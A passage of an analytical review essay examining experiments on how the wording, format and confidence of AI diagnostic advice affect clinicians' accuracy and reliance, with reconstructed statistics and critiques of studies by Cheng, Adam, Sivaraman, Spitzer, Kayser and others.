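Wrong advice explains only about half of the harmful changes, in which participants abandoned a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues count 32 trials in which a participant reached the correct answer although the model was wrong. If those were 17.4% of the trials in which the model and the participant's first answer were both wrong, there were about 184 such trials. That leaves about 145 in which the model was wrong but the participant's first answer was right. Participants made harmful changes in 10.3% of these, or about 15. The other 15 or so harmful changes must have followed an analysis with the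 correct answer. With such small numbers, even the difference between 10.3% and 5.6% could be due to chance.

Each question has only one correct option, so a participant and a model that are both right have chosen the same answer. In about 15 trials, a participant abandoned a correct answer that the model had also chosen. These trials are the best in the experiment for looking for an effect of wording, because bad advice cannot have caused the change.

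People in *What's the Difference?* rarely changed their answers after the AI agreed with them (1.2% of trials), as in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. Clinicians did so more often in at least one other study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Ear specialists and trainees assessed 1,300 images with the help of an AI system and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The AI had agreed with the first diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases.

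The cervical cancer case that Cheng and colleagues print suggests how a model's analysis could make someone doubt a correct answer. The model attributed cervical cancer mainly to persistent infection with high-risk types of human papillomavirus, and explained that the virus inserts itself into the patient's DNA, "leading to the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". The participant quoted that phrase and wrote that it had made option B seem possibly correct. Cheng and colleagues read this as anchoring, but the phrase also conveys a fact. The participant may have matched that fact to an option that mentioned something similar, so plainer wording could have had the same effect.

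Participants missed far more correct answers by ignoring good analyses than by following bad ones. When they started wrong and the model was right, they failed to reach the correct answer 63.6% of the time, or in roughly 200 trials. By comparison, there were 30 harmful changes. If they had always adopted the model's answer, their accuracy would have been 65.0% instead of 57.5%.

### The reasons participants gave

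Cheng and colleagues coded the written reasons themselves for signs of cognitive bias. They first discussed the criteria and some examples, then worked independently, looking at each participant's two answers and explanation. They settled disagreements by going back to the written criteria, and excluded ambiguous explanations. They do not report how often they agreed before discussion or how many explanations they coded.

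Authority bias, meaning deference to the AI as an expert source, was the most common label, at 58.9% of the coded cases. Confidence in these cases changed by an average of 0.234, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. Other explanations fitted anchoring or loss aversion.

Deferring to a better-informed source is not necessarily a bias. The models were right in 65.0% of trials, while participants on their own were right in 45.7%, so it was usually reasonable for participants to trust the model over their own guess. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by about five to one, and the 58.9% is not limited to harmful changes, so much of this deference probably led to correct answers. Deferring was less reasonable with the three weakest models, which were only slightly more accurate than the participants.

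In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat imaginary patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less responsive to a drug. The doctors largely went along with the labels, although the patients' recoveries contradicted them. Vinas and colleagues concede that they, too, cannot fully separate bias from reasonable reliance on a system when a doctor knows nothing about the disease, but they add that the doctors should still have noticed the recoveries.

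Deference to the model was the most frequent reason in the experiment, but it is weak evidence that language caused the harm, because people can defer after seeing only the model's preferred answer. Anchoring and loss aversion are more closely connected to wording, but the experiment's evidence for them is mostly individual examples.

People also have limited insight into why they change their minds, and these participants wrote their reasons after learning the correct answer. Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' ratings of an AI's explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them, and they suggest asking doctors to think aloud while they decide. That would at least capture their reasoning before they know whether they were right.

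### Who the participants were

Cheng and colleagues call their participants clinicians, but "medical training or clinical experience" could also describe a first-year medical student or a former nursing assistant, and the training was self-reported. Vinas and colleagues recruited through the same website, used its filter for doctors and then asked people about their profession twice more. Nobody failed these checks, but they also relied on self-report, which Vinas and colleagues list as a limitation.

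People sometimes pose as clinicians to get into paid studies. *Flagged for Fraud* (Hill, Hoel and colleagues, 2025) describes three who passed the screening for a study of hospital care that paid $100 in gift cards. One claimed to be a neurologist with 20 years of experience. The researchers became suspicious only when survey answers conflicted with what the three had told them earlier. They then found that the interviews were vague or described jobs that do not exist in that form. A multiple-choice experiment offers fewer chances to notice such problems, although $12 an hour also gives people less reason to lie.

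The participants' low starting accuracy of 45.7% adds to the doubt. Candidates typically need about 60% correct to pass, according to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*. The comparison is a little unfair, since candidates study for months and an experienced doctor may have forgotten much of the basic science. The participants also did much better than the 20% or so expected from guessing among five options. They evidently had some medical knowledge, but probably less than a typical doctor who consults a model about a patient.

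How much the analyses help depends partly on how accurate readers are to begin with. The participants gave up about 7% of their correct answers and corrected about 30% of their wrong ones. If people who started at 80% accuracy revised at those rates, they would lose 5.6 percentage points and gain 6, so the analyses would hardly help them.

More skilled readers may revise their answers at different rates. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions, first unaided and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help. They changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, or 3.1% of all decisions, which is almost the same share as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But the dermatologists started with many more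 correct answers, so those 23 were only 4.4% of them. They also corrected about half of their wrong answers. The two studies used different systems and questions, so the dermatologists' skill may not explain the difference.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group, but the real examination offers a rough substitute because candidates can return to a question and change their answer. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, analyzed the records of 27,830 candidates. In a one-hour block of about 44 questions, candidates returned to an average of 16 and changed 1.4 answers, including 0.59 from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong.

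| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, share of all questions | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Examination, share of questions revisited | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Experiment, share of all trials (reconstructed) | 16.5% | 3.2% |

Participants in the experiment had to reconsider every question, so the best comparison is with the questions that candidates revisited. Helpful changes were more than four times as common in the experiment. The models' analyses almost certainly caused most of the improvement. The participants had more wrong answers to correct than the candidates did, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

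The harmful change rates are much closer, at 3.2% and 2.5%, so a substantial part of the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured could come from people simply reconsidering their answers. The comparison is rough. Candidates choose which questions to revisit and presumably pick the ones they doubt, which would make changes more common than in an experiment where everyone must reconsider everything. But the candidates also started with more correct answers than the participants did, so the same rate of harmful changes would mean that they changed a smaller share of their correct answers to wrong ones. Baselines also differ considerably between settings. In Lambe and colleagues' study, medical students working without a model changed a tenth of all diagnoses from right to wrong.

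### Content and wording changed together

Even if the analyses did cause most of the harmful changes, the experiment could not show that their wording was responsible, because each model also chose its own facts and reached its own answer. Cheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, itself one of the eight models, to check the claims in the analyses. It found few false claims from the larger models and more from the smaller ones. Some of the harm from the smaller models may therefore have come from false claims.

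Cheng and colleagues instructed each model to act as decision support for physicians and recommend treatments, although many of the questions are about a diagnosis or a biological mechanism. The printed instructions have a place for the clinical question but no separate place for the answer options, unlike the paper's instructions for the simulated readers.

The effect is visible in the analyses of a question about an eight-year-old boy who came home from summer camp with a fever, a sore throat and itchy eyes. The question asks which of five viruses is the most likely cause. Llama-3.1-8B concluded that he had "viral pharyngitis", which is not one of the options. It also suggested considering preventive antibiotics for people close to him, although its analysis stated that antibiotics do not help against viral pharyngitis. The SFT version of Tülu attributed the illness to "an infectious agent"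 and recommended tests. The DPO version named adenovirus, one of the five options. Readers of the other two analyses still had to choose among the five viruses themselves. Vague conclusions like these may also help explain why participants so often failed to benefit when the model was right, and how some reached the correct answer when it was wrong.

The two versions of Tülu, the same small model trained in different ways, come closest to a comparison of presentation alone. Developers trained the SFT version on examples of good answers and the DPO version on pairs of answers in which one was preferable. The two were almost equally accurate, at 50.0% and 50.6%, yet participants changed their answers in 30.9% of trials after reading the SFT version's analyses and in 19.0% after reading the DPO version's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if the two were equally influential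 and all trials were independent. The SFT version's text seems to have changed more people's minds, toward both right and wrong answers. But two models with the same accuracy can be right about different questions and offer different facts, as these two did about the boy from summer camp.

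## The same advice worded as an instruction, a warning, a gain or a loss

To avoid the problem with the two versions of Tülu, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only its wording. Few experimenters have done this with clinicians. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice and found only two that compared styles of communication. In one, "assertive" advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes towards the system, and the other appears to be an experiment about calling the police.

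### A recommendation or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people responded to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight call summaries, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

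Four of the five groups also saw advice from GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones. Adam and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it, training each further on a small set of examples. The biased version favored calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, while the other treated all the men alike. According to *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022), participants did not know that the model might be biased.

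GPT-2's output was either police or medical help, with no explanation. When the output was police help, the prescriptive groups saw "our model thinks you should call for police help" and the descriptive groups saw "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When it was medical help, the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation to send medical help and the descriptive groups saw no flag.

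Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. Suppose clinicians call the police for 40% of the men when the model favors medical help. An odds ratio of 2.82 would mean that they call the police for 65% when the model favors calling the police, and an odds ratio of 0.87 would mean 37%.

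The table gives the results for clinicians, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The adherence column compares the odds of calling the police when the model favored doing so with the odds when the model did not. The last two columns compare the odds for different patients.

| Group | Clinicians | Adherence | African-American v. Caucasian | Muslim v. religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
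| No advice | 102 | – | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 87 | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 90 | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 80 | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |
| Flag, biased model | 79 | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

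Clinicians who received no advice showed no detectable racial or religious bias. Those who read the biased model's recommendations called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but those who saw its flags showed no detectable increase. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed people to keep their original, unbiased judgment. Adam explains in Nadis's article that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people interpret the situation themselves.

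That conclusion requires the effects under the two wordings to differ from each other, and a significant effect in one group but not in the other isn't enough to show this. For adherence to the biased model, the effects clearly differ, since the intervals do not overlap. The intervals for race and religion do overlap, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A better check is to divide the odds ratio under one wording by the odds ratio under the other. The figures below are these ratios, calculated from the published results. A value of 1 would mean that the wording made no difference.

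| Recommendation divided by flag | Clinicians | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence, biased model | 3.2 (1.8–6.0) | 3.9 (2.3–6.4) |
| Adherence, unbiased model | 1.7 (0.95–3.2) | 2.4 (1.4–4.2) |
| Effect of race, biased model | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.5 (0.96–2.4) |
| Effect of religion, biased model | 1.9 (1.1–3.3) | 2.1 (1.3–3.3) |

There is therefore fairly good evidence that flags reduced religious disparity, but only weak evidence that they reduced racial disparity. Among clinicians who saw the biased flags, the interval for race runs up to 1.65, so it includes the disparity of 1.54 that the recommendations produced. The adherence results give some indirect support, because a flag that doesn't influence decisions can't pass on the model's bias. Participants without clinical training showed the same pattern.

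A second difficulty is that clinicians in the prescriptive groups read an explicit message on every call, while those shown flags saw no message on some calls. The adherence figure for recommendations therefore combines a push towards the police on some calls with a push towards medical help on the others, whereas the figure for flags reflects only the push towards the police. If the two recommendations were equally strong, each would account for the square root of the combined figure. For the unbiased model that is √2.74, or about 1.66, only slightly above the 1.57 for flags, so the missing message could explain nearly all of the difference between the wordings. It explains less for the biased model, where the square root is 1.68 and the figure for flags was 0.87, unless the recommendation of medical help was much stronger than the recommendation to call the police.

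It is also unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model favored the police so often that its advice seemed unreasonable. That may be right, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 1.57 and 0.87 about 5% of the time, so there may be little to explain.

The summaries stated race and religion outright, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that suggesting them through a name or an accent might have revealed biases the experiment missed. The experiment also did not score decisions as right or wrong. Ignoring a model's flags is an improvement when the model is biased, but when it is accurate, ambulance crews would have to handle some violent patients.

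### Instructions and warnings in intensive care

The closest thing to a later replication with doctors found partly opposite results. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each. For each patient, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The advice came from a system that looked up similar past patients and compared their death rates, not from a language model.

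The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had rated all the treatments beforehand, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones for each patient as optimal.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
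|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a recommendation had about twice the odds of making an optimal decision as those who saw a warning (2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12). None of the three groups that saw advice differed significantly from physicians who saw none. The experiment therefore supports recommendations over warnings more strongly than it supports recommendations over no advice.

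The physicians did much better than the recommendations because many adjusted the advice. For example, they might accept the recommended fluids but change the vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of physicians without advice. These neighboring treatments were optimal far more often than distant ones. When the recommendation was good, physicians with advice chose neighboring treatments less often than those without it.

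But physicians also adopted the exact recommendation more often, in 26.8% of cases compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Similarly, people in the police experiment adhered about equally to biased and unbiased recommendations. However, clinicians on the hotline had only two choices, so they could not follow part of the advice as the physicians could.

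The warnings also affected physicians' judgment. When the system advised against good treatments, physicians chose them in 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without advice. In the group that saw only warnings, 23 physicians commented that they would rather see what to do than what to avoid. But one clinician interviewed about intensive care for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the data and decide. Such preferences are a reason to test both recommendations and warnings, though they do not show which leads to better decisions.

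Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors from bad recommendations. They now suspect that simplicity matters more, because a single recommended treatment is quick to read and leaves doctors more attention for the patient, while several options need interpreting. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. The numbers are small, and the explanation is still a guess.

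In another experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 trauma clinicians decide under time pressure whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each clinician handled some patients without help, some with a displayed summary of the patient's information, and some with the same summary followed by a risk estimate and a recommendation. The researchers scripted the advice to be wrong in a quarter of the decisions.

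Compared with no help, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation (1.21 to 2.70) and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not significant. The timing of the answers also casts doubt on how much the recommendations contributed. In about a third of the decisions in the recommendation condition, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Both displays showed the same kind of information up to that point, but 64% of the answers clinicians had settled on by then were correct in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% in the summary condition. The recommendation could explain part of this gap, because some clinicians later corrected wrong early answers, which removed those answers from the count, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

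Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and then switched to a wrong answer in only two of them. Most had already decided when the recommendation appeared, so this is weak evidence about the effect of advice given before clinicians decide.

### Gains, costs and neutral explanations

The advice in these experiments came with little or no argument. *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Cabitza, 2027) studied the wording of explanations, with 52 obstetric nurses and 15 clinical scenarios. The explanations emphasized either what the nurses could gain by following the AI's advice or the downsides of not following it, or they were neutral.

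Both gain and loss wording led to more accurate diagnoses than neutral wording. Loss wording also greatly increased what Cabitza calls appropriate reliance, but it often increased automation bias too. The stronger response to losses is consistent with loss aversion. The experiment also examined the opposite of automation bias, where a nurse is too sure of a first judgment and dismisses correct advice.

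These findings come from the chapter's abstract, which contains no figures for accuracy, confidence or reliance, so the size of the effects is unclear. The abstract also doesn't identify who wrote the explanations or include an example, so readers can't judge whether the comparison was fair. The experiment was small, with 260 decisions per wording if every nurse judged every scenario and each wording appeared equally often. With that many decisions and an accuracy of around 70%, a difference of less than about 8 percentage points between two wordings could easily be due to chance.

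"Following this advice lowers the risk of bleeding" and "ignoring this advice raises the risk of bleeding" convey much the same fact, but a neutral explanation might leave out the bleeding altogether. If so, the nurses who read it had less information, and their lower accuracy would not be an effect of framing. Comparing the gain and loss explanations with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with the neutral ones.

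Cabitza argues that strategic framing can improve performance if the AI is reliable. The AI must also be more accurate than the nurse, because advice can change a decision only when the two disagree. Suppose that both are right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right half the time, so wording that makes nurses follow it more often, regardless of who is right, would not improve accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the nurse 70%, they disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. Wording that made nurses follow the AI in an extra fifth of these disagreements would correct 5.4 answers and make 1.4 correct answers wrong. Wording the advice as a loss therefore suits an AI that is clearly more accurate than the nurses, and a hospital would have to know that before choosing it.

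### Confident and hedged advice

Advice can also sound more or less confident. To test the effect of this, researchers could give clinicians the same facts and diagnosis, worded as "this is pneumonia" for some and "this may be pneumonia" for others, and include cases in which the diagnosis was wrong. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test with clinicians. Most of the available experiments show clinicians the AI's certainty as a score instead.

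Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed AI advice about breast cancer to 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores raised their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. When scores were low, they trusted and agreed with the AI less and took longer to decide. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar result from another study, in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. In another study they reviewed, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain.

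Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, summarizes an experiment in which confidence scores improved decisions when they matched the AI's accuracy. Scores that did not match it led people to follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Fregosi gives no figures and does not describe the participants, so it is unclear whether the result applies to clinicians.

Findings about scores may not apply to words. A clinician can compare a score of 90% with how often the system has been right at that level, but "probably" has no fixed value. Hedging also doesn't always weaken a sentence's influence. In the earwax case, the model hedged with "may", and the participant still gave up a correct answer. A hedged statement can still introduce a possibility that the reader would otherwise have left out.

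### What each experiment held constant

The lung cancer problem isolated the effect of wording more cleanly than any of these experiments, because each survival figure had an exactly equivalent mortality figure.

| Experiment | Held constant | Changed along with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | The calls, and the model behind the advice | Whether medical help got an explicit message, and whether the advice named a danger or an action |
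| Sivaraman and colleagues | The cases, and the risk estimates behind the advice | Which treatments the advice named, and how many |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | The kind of patient information on the display | Whether a risk estimate and a recommendation followed |
| Cabitza | The type of task, and the use of an explanation | Possibly the facts in the explanation |

Adam and colleagues came closest to varying wording alone, because both forms of their advice expressed the same choice by the same model. But the flag mentioned only a "risk of violence", while the recommendation was to "call for police help", with no reason given. A clinician could believe the flag and still think the risk too small to justify calling the police. The comparison would have isolated wording much better with two more groups, one that was told the model had found no risk of violence whenever there was no flag,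 and one that was given the recommendation with its reason.

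## A bare answer, a list of possibilities or step-by-step reasoning

A model can name one diagnosis, rank several, or set out the findings behind its choice, all in the same neutral tone. The form of the answer affects how many possibilities a doctor reads about, how much they can check and how long the reading takes. It often changes the content too, because a model that must list five diagnoses has to add four that it could otherwise have left out.

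### One patient in three formats

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from short vignettes with CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or to read one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4. For these, the researchers asked the model simply to diagnose the patient, to list and explain possible diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. They answered only once per patient, so the experiment can't show who changed their mind.

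The article dates the experiment to late 2025, but an earlier version, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (2025), was posted in March of that year with the same results, so the experiment must have taken place by then. It used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024.

One vignette described a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, and abnormal lymph nodes and vertebrae. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Spitzer and colleagues print all three outputs for her:

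- The plain answer was a short paragraph. It went through the scans and concluded that she had metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", which is a type of uveal melanoma.
- The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and suggested that the mass near the eye could have spread from elsewhere. None of its five diagnoses was melanoma.
- The step-by-step output named metastatic melanoma of the eye in its first sentence and then gave six supporting points.

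The plain answer therefore contained some explanation, and the "reasoning" came after the diagnosis and justified it. One of the six points was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the vignette gave no pathology result. It mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. The list also differed from the other two outputs in content, and a radiologist who relied on it would have looked for the wrong cancer.

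### Reasoning came out ahead

The gains below are in percentage points over the 24 radiologists who worked without AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Format | Radiologists | Average length | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 63 words | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 209 words | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis), 16 of 20 (any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
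| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy over no AI. Radiologists who read it were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who read the list (3.2 to 16.3). The advantage over the plain answer is barely significant and would not remain so after a standard correction for comparing three formats, though the advantage over the list would.

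Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the model is right. Their evidence is adherence, measured here as the share of final diagnoses that matched the model's, or the first one when the model gave a list. The table shows ranges because adherence also varied with whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | Adherence when GPT-4 was right | Adherence when GPT-4 was wrong | Cases GPT-4 got wrong |
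|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% | 5 |
| Ranked list | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% | 4 |

Radiologists with the list gave the model's wrong diagnosis more than twice as often as the others. But those with step-by-step reasoning did no better on this measure than those with the plain answer. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, announced that short answers and unelaborated lists can lead to misplaced confidence in the AI. The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this for short answers. The lists did elaborate, giving reasons for or against each diagnosis, and were the longest of the three outputs.

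### Where the advantage came from

The published percentages fit 320 correct diagnoses out of 360 in the plain-answer group when the model was right, and 340 out of 368 in the reasoning group. These correct diagnoses make up 66.7% and 73.9% of all the diagnoses each group made, so they account for roughly all of the reasoning group's 7.2-point lead in accuracy. The cases where the model was wrong must therefore have added about equally to the two groups' accuracy, which makes it unlikely that reasoning helped radiologists catch errors.

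Around 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it explained step by step. A difference of one case is far too small to show that the step-by-step prompt makes GPT-4 more accurate. The other 2.7 points come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 89%.

When the diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 90.8% of the time with correct reasoning and 94.0% with incorrect reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of the explanation made little difference to adherence. If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning, they should have been less willing to accept a diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty. Perhaps they recognized a correct diagnosis whatever the model's reasoning, but then the reasoning was not what helped them.

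Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, to separate the effect of format from that of the AI's accuracy. Participants' accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the plain answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. Reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, and the list did at least as well.

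The percentages in this check fit a subset of only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. The check can therefore show that format matters little when the model is right, but not whether reasoning protects doctors from the model's mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the restriction also removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

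In another check, they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the plain answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. This is the best evidence for an effect of format, but the adjustment may favor reasoning. The adherence figures imply that about 12 of the 20 step-by-step explanations contained errors, compared with 5 of the 20 plain ones, probably in part because longer texts have more room for them. If the statistical model assumes that an error in the explanation makes a correct diagnosis less likely, it adjusts the reasoning group's results upward more than the plain-answer group's, even if the errors were too minor to mislead anyone.

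Length could help explain why reasoning beat the plain answer, which was a third as long, but not why it beat the list, which was slightly longer. The researchers adjusted for length, but every plain answer was short and nearly every reasoned one was long, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning. A 190-word answer without reasoning would have been a better comparison.

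### Whether a list narrows a doctor's thinking

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of diagnoses may lead doctors to settle on one too early, even though medical schools teach doctors to consider several diagnoses to avoid this. They cite research in which people tended not to notice that a branch was missing from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. A list of five diagnoses may likewise seem complete, so a radiologist may choose among the five without thinking of a sixth. The correct diagnosis was missing from the list in 4 of the 20 cases, apparently including the case of the woman with melanoma.

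The adherence figures are consistent with this idea but are weak evidence for it. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, the plain answer in five and the reasoning in four, and these were not all the same cases. Some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. A radiologist working alone might well have written "metastatic carcinoma" for the woman with melanoma, and in the list group this would have counted as adherence to wrong advice. A fairer test would subtract how often radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnosis. It would also separate out the three cases in which the correct diagnosis was second on the list, because radiologists who chose the first diagnosis there had also been shown the correct one.

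Spitzer and colleagues think that lists may suit more accurate models, whose first suggestion is seldom wrong.

### Text and heatmaps with the same advice

Formats are easier to compare when the advice stays the same. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. They were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion came with no explanation, a sentence or two of text, a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, or both text and a heatmap.

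The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every format, and the researchers rotated the images so that each appeared equally often in all four formats. They told participants that each format came from a different AI, although the same system produced all the suggestions. A model trained on hospital radiology reports wrote the text. The system itself made the errors in the advice and explanations, unlike in experiments where researchers write misleading explanations on purpose.

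Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only text, and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other three formats.

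These results are consistent with each other. If an AI is right 70% of the time, agreeing with it 3.5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, would improve accuracy by only 1.4 points, too little for this experiment to detect. Text alone could therefore make participants easier to mislead without visibly changing their average accuracy.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. The most misleading combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively accurate explanation. A text can correctly describe a shadow on the lung, for example, but attribute it to the wrong disease. In these cases, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI when they saw a text explanation than when they saw none. Checking the facts in an explanation is therefore not enough to catch a wrong conclusion.

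The reason adding a heatmap helped is less clear. Participants in the combined format read the same kind of text, so if text alone were persuasive, it should have misled them too. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined what they read with what they saw. A heatmap centered on the wrong part of the lung is easy to notice, and participants who correctly rejected a suggestion rated heatmaps as more useful when the heatmaps were poor. Some differences between formats were no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text with a heatmap remained when a good explanation came with a correct suggestion and when a poor explanation came with a wrong one.

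When participants ranked the formats by preference, text came first on average, followed by the combination, no explanation and the heatmap. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that let its doctors choose a format would probably have ended up with text, which misled participants most when the AI was wrong.

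### An explanation that left doses unchanged

Nagendran and colleagues found in 2023 that adding an explanation to AI advice may have no measurable effect. In their sepsis experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, the AI's suggested doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. When the same suggestions came with an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The average shift in the vasopressor dose was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted fluid doses by 70 ml an hour, which was not significant.

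The AI in this experiment sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a dose for each group. It was not a language model. Its basic explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the typical member of their group. This gave doctors some indication of why the system had put the patient in that group, but not of why the recommended dose would help. Several doctors said the measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

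An explanation that gave a medical argument for the dose might have had more influence. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the doses alone may have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. Because shifts in either direction counted equally, an explanation that persuaded some doctors and put off others could have left the average unchanged.

### The same reasons in four layouts

A language model's reasons can also appear as a diagram or a table. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four layouts with 22 general practitioners, who each diagnosed 40 patients with lung conditions that are hard to tell apart, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The doctors studied each case for up to 90 seconds, read the diagnosis and explanation from a simulated conversational AI, and chose among three options. The AI made errors more often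 in half of the cases. The layouts rearranged the information without adding medical evidence, so this study isolates the effect of form better than the comparison of GPT-4's outputs does.

Workload is the doctors' own rating of mental effort, with lower scores meaning less effort. Trust is on a five-point scale.

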